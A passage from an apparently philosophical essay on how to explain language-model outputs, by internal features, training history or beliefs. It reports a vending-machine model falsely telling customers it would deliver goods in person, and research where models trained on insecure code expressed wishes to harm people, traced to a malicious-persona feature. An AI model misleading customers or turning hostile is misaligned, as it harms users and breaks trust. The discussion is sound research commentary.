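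Features carry over from one network to another better than neurons do, at least when the networks are closely related. Marks and colleagues report that sparse autoencoders trained on a network typically still work well after the network is trained further. They also describe work by Lu and colleagues, who found a direction in several models that they call the Assistant Axis. The Assistant is at one end, close to helpful professional people. Pushing a model's activations toward the other end seems to make it stop identifying as an AI assistant. The same axis exists in these models before they are trained as assistants. Several studies also suggest that other language models add numbers much as Claude added 36 and 59.

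So one generalisation over features might be that moving any of these models' activations away from the Assistant's end of its axis makes the model act less like an assistant. The axis can consist of different numbers in each model, but the axes respond to the same things and have the same effects. Fodor's own generalisations likewise group people's states by content and causal role, whatever the states are made of. This gives defenders of the comparison some support, because it suggests that the kinds researchers find inside models could one day appear in psychological laws.

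At present the most general laws don't mention features. A user can say that a chatbot will send a tourist to Canberra because it wants to help and believes that parliament meets there, and can say the same of chatbots from five companies without knowing whether their features match. This weakens (4), the conclusion that nobody can leave internal findings out. But it also makes such findings more useful, because models don't share a biology as people do, so somebody has to check that a generalisation true of one model is true of the next. That check can use behaviour or internals, but if two models pass the same tests by different mechanisms, only examining their internals will reveal the difference before an unusual case makes their answers diverge.

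### Explaining an output by training

We usually explain what a person said by her beliefs or her brain. For a language model, we can also use a detailed record of how it was trained. *Explanation in an Emerging Science of Large Language Models* separates explanations by mechanism from those based on how training unfolds or on statistical theory, and time scale is one of the ways it sorts them. An account of training often explains an output by itself.

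Chatbots' remarks about their own feelings are poor evidence that they have any. People constantly write about their feelings, so a network trained on their writing will produce such remarks whether or not it has feelings. Shevlin takes this argument from a model's history more seriously than the argument that its algorithm leaves no room for mental states. He also mentions a Claude model running a vending-machine business, which told customers that it would deliver goods in person, wearing a blue blazer and a red tie. The training text explains this statement, and attributing to the model a belief that it owned a blazer would not have helped explain anything else it did.

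The best-known case for explaining outputs by training is "Embers of Autoregression" (2023) by Tom McCoy and colleagues. Millière and Buckner cite it among studies of how small changes to a task can make a model fail. McCoy and colleagues reasoned that a network that had learned to predict text should do better when the right answer is probable text, even on tasks where probability is irrelevant. One task was to decode a cipher that moves each letter 13 places along the alphabet, so that "stay here" becomes "fgnl urer". Anyone who knows the rule can decode an improbable sentence as easily as a probable one. GPT-4 decoded 51% of the messages correctly when the answer was a probable sentence, and 13% when it was an improbable one.

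Saying that the model knows how to decode the cipher doesn't predict such a difference. Someone could add that the model expects people to write ordinary sentences, but that belief gives it no reason to get the letters wrong. Researchers could look for the mechanism, but McCoy and colleagues predicted the pattern without one. The model's training explains this output better than either its beliefs or its mechanism.

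The following year they ran similar tests on o1, an early OpenAI model trained to write out its reasoning before answering. It did much better, especially on rare versions of common tasks, such as making an acronym from the second letters of words. It was still more accurate, and used fewer reasoning tokens, when the answer was probable text. Developers have since trained models far more heavily on reasoning, so neither result shows how current models handle ciphers, and an explanation based on the earlier training would have to be revised for them.

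A model's written reasoning doesn't by itself show that it reasons as a person does. A person who writes out a proof uses each line to get to the next. Millière and Buckner report evidence that the steps a reasoning model writes can have little to do with whether its answer is right, and that models have sometimes done better after training on invalid or nonsensical steps. If so, a user can't infer the model's beliefs from the steps and expect those beliefs to explain the answer.

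Explaining an output by the model's training is sometimes compatible with explaining it by a belief. We can explain why a model answers "Canberra" by pointing to the thousands of places where that answer appears in its training text, just as we can explain a woman's answer by what her teacher told her. The teacher's lesson explains her answer by explaining her belief. If the model also gives the right advice to the tourist, its training plausibly explains its answer in the same way. In the cipher case, though, training explains the output without producing any belief that would make sense of it. A defender of the comparison can accept such cases, since people also have habits that their beliefs don't explain, such as writing last year's date in January despite knowing what year it is.

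Some effects of training are hard to predict without psychological terms. Researchers trained models to write insecure code in answer to ordinary requests, and the models then expressed a wish to harm people in conversations unrelated to code. Marks and colleagues explain this by asking what sort of character would write such code unasked. A malicious one might, so the training makes the Assistant more like a malicious character. Their explanation also fits the finding that the wider misbehaviour didn't appear when researchers kept the same code but had the user ask for insecure code, because the model was then only doing what the user wanted.

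A description of the training that mentioned only the code would have missed this difference. Step (4) also fails, because anyone can give the explanation in terms of character without looking inside the model. Internal findings did add something later, because Wang and colleagues could use the toxic-persona feature to predict whether a model would misbehave in this way. They also found that further training on a few hundred harmless examples was enough to correct the misbehavior.
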